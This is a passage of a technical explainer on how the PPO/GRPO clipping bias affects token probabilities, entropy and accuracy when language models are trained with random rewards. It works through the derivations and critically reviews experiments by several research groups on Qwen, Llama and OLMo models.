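The old policy samples each token with its old probability, so the expected objective is −μ times the sum of π_old·D(ρ) over the three tokens. Since ρ = π/π_old, the old probability cancels in the gradient. A token above the clip range contributes −μ·∇π and a token below it contributes +μ·∇π. (The old policy samples the third token only 2% of the time, but a given change in its probability moves its ratio fifty times as much.)

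With softmax, the derivative of a token's probability π is π·(1 − π) with respect to its own logit, and −π·π′ with respect to the logit of a token whose probability is π′. Suppose noise from earlier updates in the batch has raised the third token from 0.02 to 0.025 in one case and lowered it to 0.015 in another:

| | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old probability | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
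| **Third token has risen:** current probability | 0.82 | 0.155 | 0.025 |
| Ratio | 0.96 | 1.19 | 1.25 |
| Bias on the logit, in units of μ | +0.0205 | +0.0039 | −0.0244 |
| **Third token has fallen:** current probability | 0.855 | 0.13 | 0.015 |
| Ratio | 1.01 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Bias on the logit, in units of μ | −0.0128 | −0.0020 | +0.0148 |

Only the third token is outside the clip range in either case, so the clip never acts on the first token directly. The first token's logit still changes because softmax computes each token's probability from all three logits. When the bias lowers the third token's logit, it raises the other two logits in proportion to their tokens' current probabilities, and the first token gets 84% of the increase.

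The third token's ratio is 0.05 outside the range in both cases, but the downward push is 1.65 times as strong as the upward one because the gradient scales with the token's current probability, which is 0.025 after the rise and only 0.015 after the fall. If the two cases are equally common, the pushes sum to μ times (+0.0077, +0.0019, −0.0096), which favours the most likely token at the expense of the least likely one.

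The probabilities change in a similar way. For a small gradient step of size η, the first token's probability rises by 0.0030·ημ in the first case and falls by 0.0016·ημ in the second. The second token's probability falls in the first case, even though its logit rises, because the first token's logit rises by more.

Each of these pushes reverses only part of the change caused by noise. The likely token gains over many batches because the bias reverses the unlikely token's rises in probability more strongly than its falls.

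Treating the two cases as equally common probably understates the imbalance. A token reaches the upper limit when its log-probability rises by 0.182 (the logarithm of 1.2), but reaches the lower limit only when it falls by 0.223. For an unlikely token, a change in the logit changes the log-probability by almost the same amount, so raising the logit by 0.2 gives a ratio of about 1.22, which is outside the range, while lowering it by 0.2 gives about 0.82, which is still inside.

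To estimate the size of this effect roughly, suppose the logarithm of an unlikely token's ratio is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1. The ratio is then above 1.2 about 3.4% of the time and below 0.8 about 1.3% of the time. Once the stronger gradient at higher probabilities is included, the downward pushes outweigh the upward ones by about 4.3 to 1. If the lower limit were 1/1.2 instead of 0.8, both limits would be equally far from 1 in log terms, and the imbalance would shrink to about 1.6 to 1. Most of the imbalance therefore comes from the position of the limits, and the rest from the scaling of the gradient. The imbalance also depends on how noisy training is. With a standard deviation of 0.3 and limits of 0.8 and 1.2, it is about 2.6 to 1.

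Symmetric noise is a reasonable assumption for the first update on a batch when γ = 0.5, because the advantages are then symmetric around zero. At other values of γ they aren't, and large rises could be more or less common than large falls, depending on how the contributions to the update add up within a batch.

### Shared parameters, Adam and real models

These calculations treat each logit as a parameter that training can adjust separately. In a real model, all tokens share the same parameters, so an update that changes one token's logit also changes many others. The Adam optimiser also averages each gradient with earlier ones, so a ratio can keep moving away from 1 for a while after the clip has removed the token's gradient. Either effect could weaken or reverse the imbalance.

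Park and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-3B with AdamW, a common variant of Adam. After one ordinary update, they copied the model and the optimiser state, then ran the second update four times from that same point: without clipping, with only the lower clip, with only the upper clip, and with both. They compared the resulting policy entropy, which measures how spread out the next-token probabilities are. It is low when one token dominates. On its own, the upper clip lowered entropy by 0.0016, while the lower clip raised it by 0.0005. The upper clip's effect was about three times as large, and still more than twice as large when the other clip was also active.

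So the upper clip can outweigh the lower one in a real model too. But this experiment used true rewards and covered only one update after the first, and a fall in entropy doesn't mean that every likely token gained probability.

Clipping does not favour likely tokens in every policy. Park and colleagues prove results about entropy for policies in which one token dominates. One of their conditions is that this token's probability be at least 1/(1 + ε_high), the same 0.83 cutoff. Another is much stricter for a realistic vocabulary. With 150,000 tokens, the dominant token needs a probability of about 0.987. Before training, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct gave one token a probability of at least 0.99 at 63% of positions, so it met this condition there.

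At the other extreme, Park and colleagues trained a model with freshly initialised weights on random rewards. Its next-token probabilities were close to uniform, and its entropy stayed roughly constant. The three-token example suggests why. When the bias pushes an unlikely token down, the other tokens gain in proportion to their probabilities, so in a uniform policy they gain equally.

When Shao and colleagues trained the pretrained model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, the average probability it gave to the tokens in its own training rollouts rose over 300 steps with clipping and stayed roughly level without it. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found a similar drift towards the option that was more likely at the start when they ran GRPO on a toy problem with two equally good choices and no language model. Both results are in the direction the argument predicts. However, the rise in average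 probability doesn't establish the cause, because the unreachable upper limit, the unequal distances to the two limits, or some other effect of clipping on the size of the updates could have produced the same rise.

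## What each side of the clip does to entropy

When a policy concentrates on tokens that were already likely, its entropy falls. Entropy is a more complete measure than the average probability that Shao and colleagues tracked, because it covers every token the model could have written at a position, not only the one it wrote. In a September 2025 paper, Park and colleagues show that the lower clip usually raises entropy and the upper clip usually lowers it. Chen and colleagues (December 2025) also find that clipping lowers entropy under random rewards, but they deny that this explains the gains in accuracy.

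### How one logit changes entropy

The entropy of the policy at one position in the text is

H = −Σ π(a)·log π(a)

where the sum runs over every token a in the vocabulary. The quantity −log π(a) is the token's surprise, which is small for likely tokens and large for unlikely ones. Entropy is the average surprise when the policy samples from its own distribution. It is 0 if one token has all the probability and about 11.9 if 150,000 tokens share it equally. The three-token policy from the earlier example, with probabilities 0.85, 0.13 and 0.02, has an entropy of 0.48.

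Raising the logit of token a by a small amount lowers the entropy by that amount times

Q(a) = π(a)·(log π(a) + H)

Q is positive for a token whose surprise is below the average H, so raising its logit makes the policy more concentrated. If the token's surprise is above H, Q is negative and raising its logit spreads the probability out. Surprise equals H at a probability of e^(−H), which is 0.62 in the example, so only the 0.85 token has a positive Q.

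When the clip doesn't act, random rewards raise and lower each logit equally on average, so the first-order change in entropy (the part proportional to the step size η) is zero on average. A common approximation equates the entropy change with minus the covariance between a response's log-probability and its advantage. Chen and colleagues point out that this approximation predicts constant entropy under random rewards. Their experiments contradict that prediction, partly because the approximation leaves out the clip.

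### Two opposed terms

The revised paper by Park and colleagues gives a general formula for the entropy change after one gradient step, with separate terms for the unclipped gradient, the lower clip and the upper clip. Under random rewards the unclipped term vanishes, which leaves a corollary with two terms:

ΔH ≈ μ·η·d · [ p·(E[Q] − E[Q | below]) − q·(E[Q] − E[Q | above]) ]

Here μ is the mean positive part of the advantage, as before, and d is the expected number of times the old policy reaches this position. A token is "below" if its ratio is under 1 − ε and "above" if its ratio is over 1 + ε. The total probabilities of these two groups under the current policy are p and q, respectively. E[Q] is the average of Q over tokens sampled from the current policy, and E[Q | below] is the same average over only the tokens below the range.

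The lower clip leaves a net upward push on tokens whose ratio has fallen below the clip range. If those tokens are unlikely, the push spreads probability out and entropy rises. The upper clip leaves a net downward push on tokens whose ratio has risen above the range. If those tokens are unlikely, probability returns to the likely tokens and entropy falls.

The formula's two terms follow from the clipping bias derived earlier. We use the softmax derivative to convert the pushes on the clipped tokens into logit changes, multiply each change by −Q, and add the results.

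The three-token example shows how they compare. In one case noise has raised the third token from 0.02 to 0.025, and in the other it has lowered it to 0.015, with d set to 1:

| | Third token at 0.025 | Third token at 0.015 |
|---|---|---|
| Clip that acts | upper | lower |
| Probability outside the range | q = 0.025 | p = 0.015 |
| E[Q] | 0.199 | 0.196 |
| Q of the third token | −0.079 | −0.056 |
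| Entropy change, in units of ημ | −0.0069 | +0.0038 |

The upper clip's effect is 1.8 times as large as the lower clip's, mostly because the third token has more probability after a rise than after a fall. In this example, entropy therefore falls overall if both cases are equally common. The corollary does not determine which term is larger in general, since that depends on how many tokens leave the range on each side and how likely those tokens are.

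Park and colleagues derive a second version for the natural policy gradient, a method that measures the size of a step by how much the probabilities change instead of the parameters. The formula is simpler:

ΔH ≈ μ·η·d · [ p·(average surprise below − H) − q·(average surprise above − H) ]

Each clip's effect now depends only on whether the clipped tokens are more surprising than average. In the three-token example, the upper clip changes entropy by −0.079 and the lower clip by +0.056, in the same units as before, so the upper clip's effect is still 1.4 times as large. Neither version models AdamW, the optimiser used in the experiments, but both give the same signs for these changes.

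### The dominant-token condition

The clips do not always change entropy in these directions. Suppose a model has two options with probabilities 0.70 and 0.30, and noise moves them to 0.55 and 0.45. The likelier option now has a ratio of 0.79, so the lower clip pushes its probability back up. This moves the policy away from an even split, which reduces entropy.

Park and colleagues rule out such cases by assuming that one token holds most of the probability. Their proof for the ordinary policy gradient considers a single update from the old policy in which the model sampled this dominant token. It has three steps:

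1. The dominant token stays inside the clip range. It can't exceed the upper limit because its probability can't exceed 1, and the assumption also keeps one update from taking it below the lower limit. Any clipped token must therefore be one of the others.
2. Each of the other tokens has a probability below e^(−H), so its Q is negative or zero.
3. E[Q] is never negative, because it equals the covariance between π(a) and log π(a), which always increase together.

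Both differences in the corollary, E[Q] − E[Q | below] and E[Q] − E[Q | above], are then at least zero, so each clip's effect on entropy has the expected sign.

Vocabulary size matters in the middle step because tens of thousands of very unlikely tokens can together add a lot of entropy, which lowers the dividing line e^(−H) towards the probabilities of the other tokens. For a vocabulary of 150,000, this leads to a strict requirement that the dominant token have a probability of about 0.987, but that figure comes from a loose inequality. Solving the exact inequality numerically shows that the step works whenever the other tokens together have at most about 13% of the probability after the update. A dominant token at 0.9 therefore usually qualifies, and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct had such a token at 78% of positions before training.

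The share is at least as high in a much larger model from the same family. Across five sets of math and science questions, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct gave one token a probability of at least 0.9 at 85% to 92% of positions. Meta's Llama3-70B-Instruct did so at 66% to 82%. Both models were measured before reinforcement learning, which usually concentrates the probabilities further.

The proof also suggests when each clip acts. If the dominant token receives a positive advantage, its probability rises and the others fall, possibly below their lower limits. If it receives a negative advantage, the others rise, possibly past their upper limits. Random rewards make both cases equally common, so the theorem gives the direction of each clip's effect on entropy but not which effect is larger. That depends on the unequal distances to the two limits and the scaling of the gradient, both discussed in the previous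 section.

When all tokens at a position are equally likely, each has average surprise, so Q is zero for every token and both terms of the corollary are zero. Park and colleagues trained a freshly initialised Qwen2.5-1.5B, which comes close to this case. Over 30 epochs with both clips on, its entropy varied by only about 0.00004. Turning off either clip made little difference, with variations of 0.00005 and 0.00006.

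This control is weaker than it looks. With the usual limits of 0.8 and 1.2, clipping almost never happened in this model, so the experiment used a narrower range of 0.98 to 1.02. The probabilities were evidently changing very little, and entropy near its maximum barely responds to small changes of any kind. The result agrees with the theory, but a model that was hardly changing would also have produced it.

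### Random-reward training runs

The main experiments trained two small pretrained models, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, with coin-flip rewards on GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school math problems. The trainer sampled eight rollouts per prompt and made 16 updates per batch, twice as many as Shao and colleagues used, which gave the clip more opportunities to act. It used no KL penalty and did not divide the advantages by the group's standard deviation. Leaving out that division changes the size of μ, but the advantages still average zero.

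Park and colleagues estimated E[Q] − E[Q | below] and E[Q] − E[Q | above] during these runs. Both differences stayed positive throughout in both models. These estimates are better evidence that the signs hold in practice than the dominant-token theorem is, because they cover updates well after the first and positions where no token dominates.

They then varied the two limits separately. Moving the lower limit closer to 1, which made the lower clip act more often, raised entropy, while moving the upper limit closer to 1 lowered it. With both limits at the standard distance of 0.2 from 1, entropy fell, so the upper clip had the stronger effect. With only the lower clip on, entropy rose. The two clips still had opposite effects when they added a KL penalty with a weight of 0.001.

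Entropy also fell under equal clipping distances in two models outside the Qwen family, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and OLMo-2-1B-Instruct. The OLMo run used a narrower clipping range, from 0.9 to 1.1, because training at the standard setting was slow. In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, entropy also fell when the probability of success was 0.3 or 0.7 rather than 0.5, and when rewards were drawn from a normal distribution.

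Over a whole training run, policies trained under different settings diverge as updates accumulate, so a difference in entropy could come indirectly from something other than the clip. The matched AdamW test described earlier avoids this by isolating a single update. In that test, the lower clip raised entropy slightly and the upper clip reduced it by a larger amount, on average over 18 combinations of training configuration, checkpoint and batch, covering nearly 400,000 response tokens. The test used true rewards, so it shows that the effects have the same signs with a real network and optimiser, but the evidence for random rewards comes from the longer runs.

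### Noise alone can change entropy

The corollary leaves out everything proportional to η² or higher. Chen and colleagues calculate the η² term for training without clipping and find that random rewards do change entropy on average, although the average advantage is zero. For responses one token long, their result is

E[ΔH] = −c·Φ(π_old)·η² + terms of order η⁴

where c = (1 − 2^(1−G))/(2G), or about 0.031 for groups of 16. (The main text of the paper omits the 2 in the denominator, but the appendix and the numerical example include it.) The factor Φ depends on how skewed the old policy is. Entropy falls if Φ is positive and rises if it is negative.

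With only two options, of probability β and 1 − β, the factor is

Φ = 1 + (1 − 2β)·log( β/(1 − β) )

Noise lowers the entropy of a fairly balanced policy (β between 0.176 and 0.824) and raises the entropy of a more skewed one.

A small calculation shows why. Suppose noise shifts the log-odds, log(β/(1 − β)), by 0.5 up or down with equal probability:

| Starting β | Entropy before | After +0.5 | After −0.5 | Average after |
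|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.663 | 0.663 | 0.663 |
| 0.9 | 0.325 | 0.236 | 0.431 | 0.333 |

An even split has the highest possible entropy, so a shift in either direction lowers it. At β = 0.9, the upward shift takes the likely option to 0.937 and the downward shift takes it to 0.845, so the unlikely option loses 0.037 or gains 0.055. On average the unlikely option becomes more likely, which raises entropy by more than the random movement lowers it.

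For a larger number of options V, Φ equals V·(1 + H − S) − 1, where S is the unweighted average of the options' surprise. A long tail of very unlikely options makes S large and Φ negative. Chen and colleagues estimated Φ for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 500 problems from DeepScaleR, a collection of competition mathematics, by sampling 64 responses to each problem. Φ was negative for 358 problems (72%), which suggests that unclipped random rewards should mostly raise this model's entropy.

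The estimate is rough because it treats each complete response as a single option, and because 64 samples miss most of the unlikely responses that Φ is sensitive to. The theorem also assumes an update that divides by an option's old probability, so a rare option moves a long way when it is sampled. AdamW acting on shared parameters may not behave this way, and noise in a real model could be weaker or differently distributed.

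### The upper clip as a cap on rewarded tokens

A second theorem by Chen and colleagues, also for one-token responses, adds the upper clip. Its upper bound on the expected entropy change contains the noise term from before, a remainder, and a correction for clipping that can make the bound negative. The correction grows with the probability that an unclipped update would push a rewarded token above the upper limit, and with how far above the limit it would go.

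Chen and colleagues compress several updates on the same data into one large step, so the tokens that pass the limit are the ones that were themselves rewarded. In Park and colleagues' analysis, by contrast, a token's ratio is independent of its own reward. The clip in Chen and colleagues' theorem limits how much the probability of rewarded tokens can rise, but there is no lower clip to limit how much the probability of penalised tokens can fall. Random rewards therefore lower an unlikely token's probability by more than they raise it, and entropy falls. This describes repeated passes through a batch better than it describes the single-pass training of Shao and colleagues.

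The theorem leaves out the lower clip, which by the same reasoning would limit how far the probabilities of penalised tokens fall and so tend to raise entropy. The theorem alone therefore can't show that clipping on both sides lowers entropy.

Chen and colleagues use numbers from their training setup to check that the clipping correction is large enough to matter. They put it at −2.0 × 10⁻⁷, against at most 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ from noise and 3.4 × 10⁻⁸ from the remainder, so the expected change is negative. But this check supports the sign of the effect only under rather extreme assumptions. They assume that the ratios of clipped tokens exceed the limit by about 10 on average, so these tokens become roughly 11 times as likely in one step. They also assume a smallest token probability of 10⁻⁷, while their bound on the size of the clipping bias uses 10⁻⁶, a value at which, by their own formula, no ratio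 can exceed 1.65.

The training curves are stronger evidence. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DeepScaleR with coin-flip rewards, following the hyperparameters of Shao and colleagues. Entropy fell steadily with the clip and rose without it. The model and most of the settings match the original random-reward experiments, so this comparison is more relevant to them than Park and colleagues' results on smaller models.

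Surprisingly, clipping reverses the trend even though it affects at most 0.2% of tokens. One possible reason is that most positions have a single dominant token and contribute little entropy. Clipped tokens are mostly unlikely ones at positions where the model has several plausible continuations, and changes there affect average entropy much more.

### Where the two accounts meet

Both groups find that random rewards with the standard clip lower entropy, and both attribute the fall to the upper clip. Their theories are also compatible, because Park and colleagues put the unclipped effect at zero to first order, while Chen and colleagues calculate that it is generally nonzero at second order. The clip's term is first-order, but that doesn't guarantee that it dominates. The clip has no effect until noise has moved some ratios out of the range, so p and q themselves depend on the step size.

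Park et al. and Chen et al. explain rising entropy differently. When Park et al. turn off only the upper clip, the remaining lower clip pushes entropy up. Chen et al.'s unclipped runs have no lower clip, so the rise must have another cause, plausibly noise acting on a skewed policy. Noise may also have contributed to the rise in the runs with only the lower clip. Separating the two effects would require random-reward runs from the same starting model, some with only the lower clip and some with no clip.

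Chen and colleagues also describe clipping mainly as regularisation, which reduces the effective step size and keeps the policy near its previous state. This doesn't fit their own curves very well. A smaller step would make entropy rise more slowly, but making it fall instead requires a push in a particular direction, like the one in both groups' theorems.

### Lower entropy and accuracy

Park and colleagues suggest in the first version of their paper that falling entropy may be the main effect of random rewards and the reason these rewards influence reasoning. This is plausible because Chen and colleagues report that Agarwal and colleagues substantially improved models' reasoning by training them directly to minimise entropy, without checking any answers.

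Entropy, however, measures only how concentrated the probabilities are, not which answers are correct. Suppose a model answers one question correctly 60% of the time and gives the same wrong answer otherwise. On another question, it is correct 30% of the time, gives one wrong answer 50% of the time and a different wrong answer 20% of the time. Squaring these probabilities and rescaling them to sum to 1 lowers the entropy on both questions. Accuracy rises from 60% to 69% on the first question, because the model's most common answer is correct, but falls from 30% to 24% on the second, because a wrong answer is more common.

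The effect also depends on how the benchmark selects answers. If the model always writes its most likely token, the output changes only when a different token becomes the most likely at some position, so making the top token even more likely has no effect.

Differences between model families give another reason to doubt that falling entropy is enough to produce the gains from random rewards. Entropy fell in the Qwen, Llama and OLMo models that Park and colleagues trained, but Shao and colleagues found clear gains in Qwen models and little or none in Llama and OLMo. The comparison is indirect because the two groups used different models and training problems.

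Chen and colleagues conclude that reducing entropy is not enough to improve a model. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on harder problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, entropy fell with clipping, but accuracy showed no clear trend. In one run without clipping, accuracy improved while entropy rose, so the two have no fixed relationship. Lower entropy may still help a particular model on problems where its most likely answers are already good.

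With true rewards, low entropy can hold training back. In *Learning on the Job* (2025), Qwen3-8B steadily lost entropy and did poorly on the test tasks when trained on programming problems with an upper limit of 1.2. Raising the limit to 1.28 increased both entropy and accuracy. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) reports that mathematical performance declined both when entropy collapsed and when it grew too large. Park and colleagues report that, with true rewards, higher entropy made it more likely that at least one of several attempts was correct, while average accuracy stayed about the same.

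These results don't apply directly to random rewards. With true rewards, a varied policy occasionally finds a correct solution that a less varied one would miss, and training reinforces it. A random reward is just as likely to penalise that solution as to reinforce it, so the model learns nothing useful from the variety, and losing it does less harm.

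## The original experiments with clipping removed

To test whether clipping causes the gains in accuracy, Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards with and without clipping. The model's score on MATH-500 rose by about 21 points with clipping, but they found no robust gain without it. This is the most direct evidence for their explanation, although each way of removing the clip also changed something else about the training.

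### Three ways to disable the clip

The standard run used problems from DeepScaleR, groups of 16 rollouts and a constant learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷. The sampling temperature was 1, so the model sampled from its own probabilities without sharpening or flattening them. The run used no KL penalty, partly because a penalty would have made the effect of clipping harder to isolate.

A co-author explains on Interconnects why the team tried removing the clip. They suspected that clipping was somehow making code reasoning more likely, which in turn raised the scores, and they hoped to see both effects disappear without it. They removed it in three ways:

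| Run | Rollouts sampled per step | Rollouts per update | Updates per step | Updates in 650 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with clip | 1,024 | 128 | 8 | 5,200 |
| Clip deleted from the loss | 1,024 | 128 | 8 | 5,200 |
| Larger mini-batch | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1 | 650 |
| Smaller rollout batch | 128 | 128 | 1 | 650 |

A step here means one round of sampling and all the updates made on those rollouts.

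Without clipping, the objective is ρ·A. The ratios still drift away from 1 over the eight updates, but every token keeps its gradient.

The two batch-size changes leave clipping in the code, but they allow only one update on each set of rollouts, so every ratio is exactly 1 and clipping never takes effect. One change enlarges the mini-batch so that a single update uses all 1,024 rollouts. The other shrinks the rollout batch to 8 prompts with 16 rollouts each.

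In all three cases the expected gradient under random rewards is zero, as derived earlier.

### Accuracy, code and token probability

Shao and colleagues counted a response as code reasoning if it contained the string "python". With clipping, code reasoning became more common as accuracy rose. In their main experiments, random rewards gradually increased its share from 65% to as much as 95.6%, while most other rewards raised it to about 90% within 15 steps. None of the runs without clipping reproduced this pattern in 650 steps.

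The average probability of the tokens in the training rollouts rose only with clipping. This average measures how concentrated the policy is. When a model samples a token from its own distribution, the expected probability of that token is the sum of the squared probabilities of all possible tokens. The sum is 0.74 for a policy with probabilities 0.85, 0.13 and 0.02, and 1 for a policy that always writes the same token. The rise is consistent with the fall in entropy that Chen and colleagues measured in the same model.

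However, the average token probability can also rise because the model writes a different kind of text. Code contains many predictable tokens, such as the rest of an import statement once the model has begun it. If responses shift from prose to code for any reason, the average will probably rise even if the policy at each position stays the same. So the measurement can't establish that a more concentrated policy caused the shift to code. Comparing token probabilities separately within code and prose responses would help settle this.

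### Repeated runs

Shao and colleagues repeated all four settings with several random seeds, for 200 steps each. The runs with clipping improved consistently. The runs without it showed no meaningful improvement on average, but their results differed greatly depending on how clipping was removed.

Accuracy stayed within a narrow range in the two settings with a single update per step. Deleting the clip from the loss made the results extremely variable, and some of these runs reached high accuracy. Shao and colleagues suggest that noisy updates, together with the instability of unclipped training, can accidentally reinforce useful reasoning patterns.

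Random rewards can therefore produce a large gain without clipping. This is consistent with the derivation, because noise alone can still produce a large change in an individual run's performance. The ablation supports the narrower claim that clipping makes the gain reliable.

The best evidence for this claim is that the clipped runs improved consistently. If undirected noise had caused the improvement, some of them should have got worse. But the unclipped runs differ so much that their average is imprecise unless there are many of them, and a few lucky or unlucky seeds could change the comparison.

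The size of the gain also varied between the team's write-ups. The May 2025 post on Interconnects reported gains of 15.8 points from random rewards and 24.6 from true rewards, while the June paper reported 21.4 and 29.1. Both gains rose by about 5 points, so the cause may be a change in the setup or evaluation rather than luck.

### Eight times fewer updates

The stable, flat runs are weaker evidence for the clipping account than they appear. They remove clipping without making training unstable, but, as Shao and colleagues acknowledge, they also make one-eighth as many updates as the standard run over the same number of steps. In the repeated experiments, they made only 200 updates, which the standard run makes in 25 steps.

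The policy may not have moved far in so few updates. Random updates partly cancel, so the policy's distance from its starting point grows roughly with the square root of the number of updates. With an eighth of the updates, it moves about a third as far. Each update is also less noisy, because the larger mini-batch averages over eight times as many rollouts. Both effects would keep accuracy stable whether or not clipping mattered.

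The longer runs are more informative. After 650 steps, the run with the smaller rollout batch had made as many updates as the standard run makes in about 81 steps, with the same number of rollouts per update. Shao and colleagues report significant improvements within the first 50 steps for every reward they tried on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, although random rewards worked more slowly than the others. If that timing is typical, the run with the smaller rollout batch made enough updates to show some improvement, but it didn't improve. This favours the clipping account only slightly, because the random-reward runs in their experiments often fluctuated for a while before they improved.

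A fairer test would run the smaller rollout batch for eight times as many steps. It would then match the standard run in updates, rollouts per update and total rollouts, and differ only in always training on fresh rollouts. Training with true rewards at the same batch settings would also show how much 200 updates can change the model when there is something to learn.

### The clip as a stabiliser

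Deleting the clip from the loss avoids this problem because it leaves the number of updates and rollouts unchanged, so this run is the closest match to the standard one. But it also removes a safeguard against large updates, and losing that safeguard could affect accuracy even if clipping did not favour likely tokens.

Suppose a token's ratio has reached 3 and its advantage is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Without clipping, the gradient with respect to the token's log-probability is +3 or −3, with an average of zero and a mean square of 9. Clipping changes the +3 to 0, so the average becomes −1.5 and the mean square falls to 4.5. The updates are therefore less noisy, and on average they pull the ratio back towards the clip range. This pull is the clipping bias, so removing the clip also removes the bias's stabilising effect.

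Chen and colleagues trained R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, with random rewards and no clipping. Its MATH-500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, but at around step 150 the gradients exploded and accuracy dropped sharply.

Similar breakdowns could lower the average of the unclipped Qwen runs and hide an improvement not caused by clipping. In that case, clipping would help by keeping training stable while something else raised accuracy. The single-update runs would normally be evidence against this explanation, because they were stable and did not improve, but they may have made too few updates. The two methods therefore only partly make up for each other's weaknesses.

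### The test with rare rewards

Shao and colleagues tested their explanation with the clip in place by varying γ. At γ = 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.001, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved by 15 to 20 points on MATH-500 after an initial period in which its accuracy fluctuated. The score did not change at γ = 0, so running the training code was not enough by itself to raise it.

The results for 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 fit the clipping explanation well, since the bias is almost equally strong at all three. The similar gain at γ = 0.001 is surprising, because μ is about 125 times smaller there.

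The optimiser could explain part of this. Shao and colleagues don't list one in their settings, but trainers of language models usually use Adam or AdamW. Adam divides a running average of each parameter's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient, so it would cancel out a uniform reduction in gradient size.

Lowering γ to 0.001 doesn't shrink every gradient equally, however. Only about 1.6% of groups contain a reward, and only about one update in eight has any nonzero advantages at all. When a group does contain a reward, its advantages have the same mean square as at γ = 0.5, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. So the noise shrinks much less than the bias:

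| | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.001 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of the bias, μ | 0.48 | 0.0038 | about 125 times |
| Root mean square of the advantage | 1.0 | 0.126 | about 8 times |
| Bias relative to noise | 0.48 | 0.030 | about 16 times |

Adam's denominator depends mostly on the noise, so it offsets a factor of about 8 of the reduction and leaves the bias about 16 times weaker than at γ = 0.5. If the bias took 50 steps to produce a gain at γ = 0.5, it would take about 800 at γ = 0.001, but the runs lasted about 250 steps.

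This estimate assumes that gradients from different rollouts are roughly independent and that the ratios leave the clip range equally often at both values of γ. The second assumption is plausible with Adam, because its rescaling restores the size of the random movements. Adam also keeps moving the parameters for several updates after a gradient arrives, so ratios can leave the range even in a batch where few groups contain a reward. But the clip can only create a bias on tokens with a nonzero advantage, which remain rare.

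Adam can therefore explain why the policy moves randomly about as much at γ = 0.001 as at γ = 0.5, but not why a push from clipping would be equally effective at both. Similar gains at both values are easier to explain if they come from noise, or from something else that depends on how far the policy moves. But the sweep shows only one curve for each γ, and the run at 0.001 could have reached high accuracy by chance, as some runs with the clip deleted did. Repeating the 0.001 run with several seeds would take little compute and would be an informative test of the clipping account.

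### Why some models gain and others do not

Clipping affects every model trained this way, but random rewards do not help them all. Shao and colleagues attribute the difference to what each model already tends to do. If clipping makes a model's likely behaviour more common, accuracy should rise only in models whose likely behaviour is accurate.

They recorded how often models wrote code on MATH-500 before training, and how accurate they were with and without it:

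| Model | Responses with code | Accuracy with code | Accuracy without code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0% | 60.9% | 28.0% |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 98.0% | 21.0% | 40.0% |

Qwen often writes code and is accurate when it does, so writing more code should help it. OLMo2-7B-SFT, a version of the Allen Institute's open model OLMo 2 fine-tuned on example responses, already writes code almost all the time but is less accurate with code than without it. The base OLMo2-7B model and the Llama models write no code, so training has no code-writing to reinforce.

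The paper gives three different figures for Qwen's accuracy without code: 28.0%, 29% and 35.0%. Only 28.0% fits the overall score of 49.4%. The OLMo comparison is weaker than it looks, because 2% of 500 responses is 10, so the 40% accuracy represents about 4 correct answers.

For Qwen, Shao and colleagues also compared the responses to each problem before training and after 150 steps of random rewards. Their percentages correspond to these counts:

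| Before → after | Problems | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code → code | 268 | 164 | 155 |
| Code → prose | 57 | 34 | 41 |
| Prose → code | 142 | 34 | 98 |
| Prose → prose | 33 | 15 | 31 |
| All | 500 | 247 | 325 |

Of the 78 additional correct answers, 64 came from problems where the model switched from prose to code. Accuracy fell slightly on problems where it used code both times. This strongly links the gain to the switch, but it doesn't show that clipping caused the switch. The switch also doesn't explain all of the gain, since accuracy doubled on the 33 problems where the model used prose both times.

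Results from the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B also fit this account. The model wrote code in 53.6% of its responses and was three times as accurate when it did, but it improved only after about 100 steps of training with random rewards. A slower start makes sense if clipping favours whichever option is already more likely, because responses with and without code were almost equally common.

The OLMo 2 results are harder to explain. Mao and colleagues took versions of OLMo-2-7B saved during its original training and trained them on synthetic arithmetic problems with random rewards. A version from the end of the main pretraining phase gained 4.3 percentage points on average. A version from shortly afterwards, when the developers had begun training on more carefully selected data, gained 26.8 points. Four of the later version's eight runs raised its accuracy from 13.5% to between 59.0% and 77.5%.

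So a model from a family that did not benefit in the original experiments can gain substantially, depending on the task and the stage of training. The model's low starting accuracy is a problem for the simplest version of the account, because its most likely answers were mostly wrong. Shao and colleagues could reply that the model's likely way of working matters more than its likely answers, and that a habit such as writing out each calculation might be sound even when the final answers are often wrong. That is possible, but the account is then harder to test unless researchers identify the relevant behaviour before training.

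The gains were also unreliable. Across twelve versions from this later phase, the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and only three versions gained more than 10 points. Testing one version of a model with one or two seeds can therefore give a misleading picture of whether random rewards help it.

### From conjecture to explanation

In June 2025, Shao and colleagues were mostly cautious about the mechanism. They headed the relevant appendix "Conjecture" and wrote that factors other than clipping might contribute. But in a paragraph on implications, they stated without qualification that clipping provides a meaningful training signal.

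According to the abstract of the February 2026 version, the paper explains the gains by showing that "GRPO exhibits a clipping bias", which can amplify behaviour learned in pretraining. This abstract is firmer and no longer leaves the exact mechanism to future work. The plain-language summary for the ICML version also attributes the result to a bias in the training algorithm.

The derivation justifies the claim that the bias exists, and the measurements of entropy and token probability make it reasonable to think the bias can amplify likely behaviour. The further claim that it accounts for most of a 21-point gain depends mainly on the ablation, and the revised abstract cites no new clipping experiment to support that claim.

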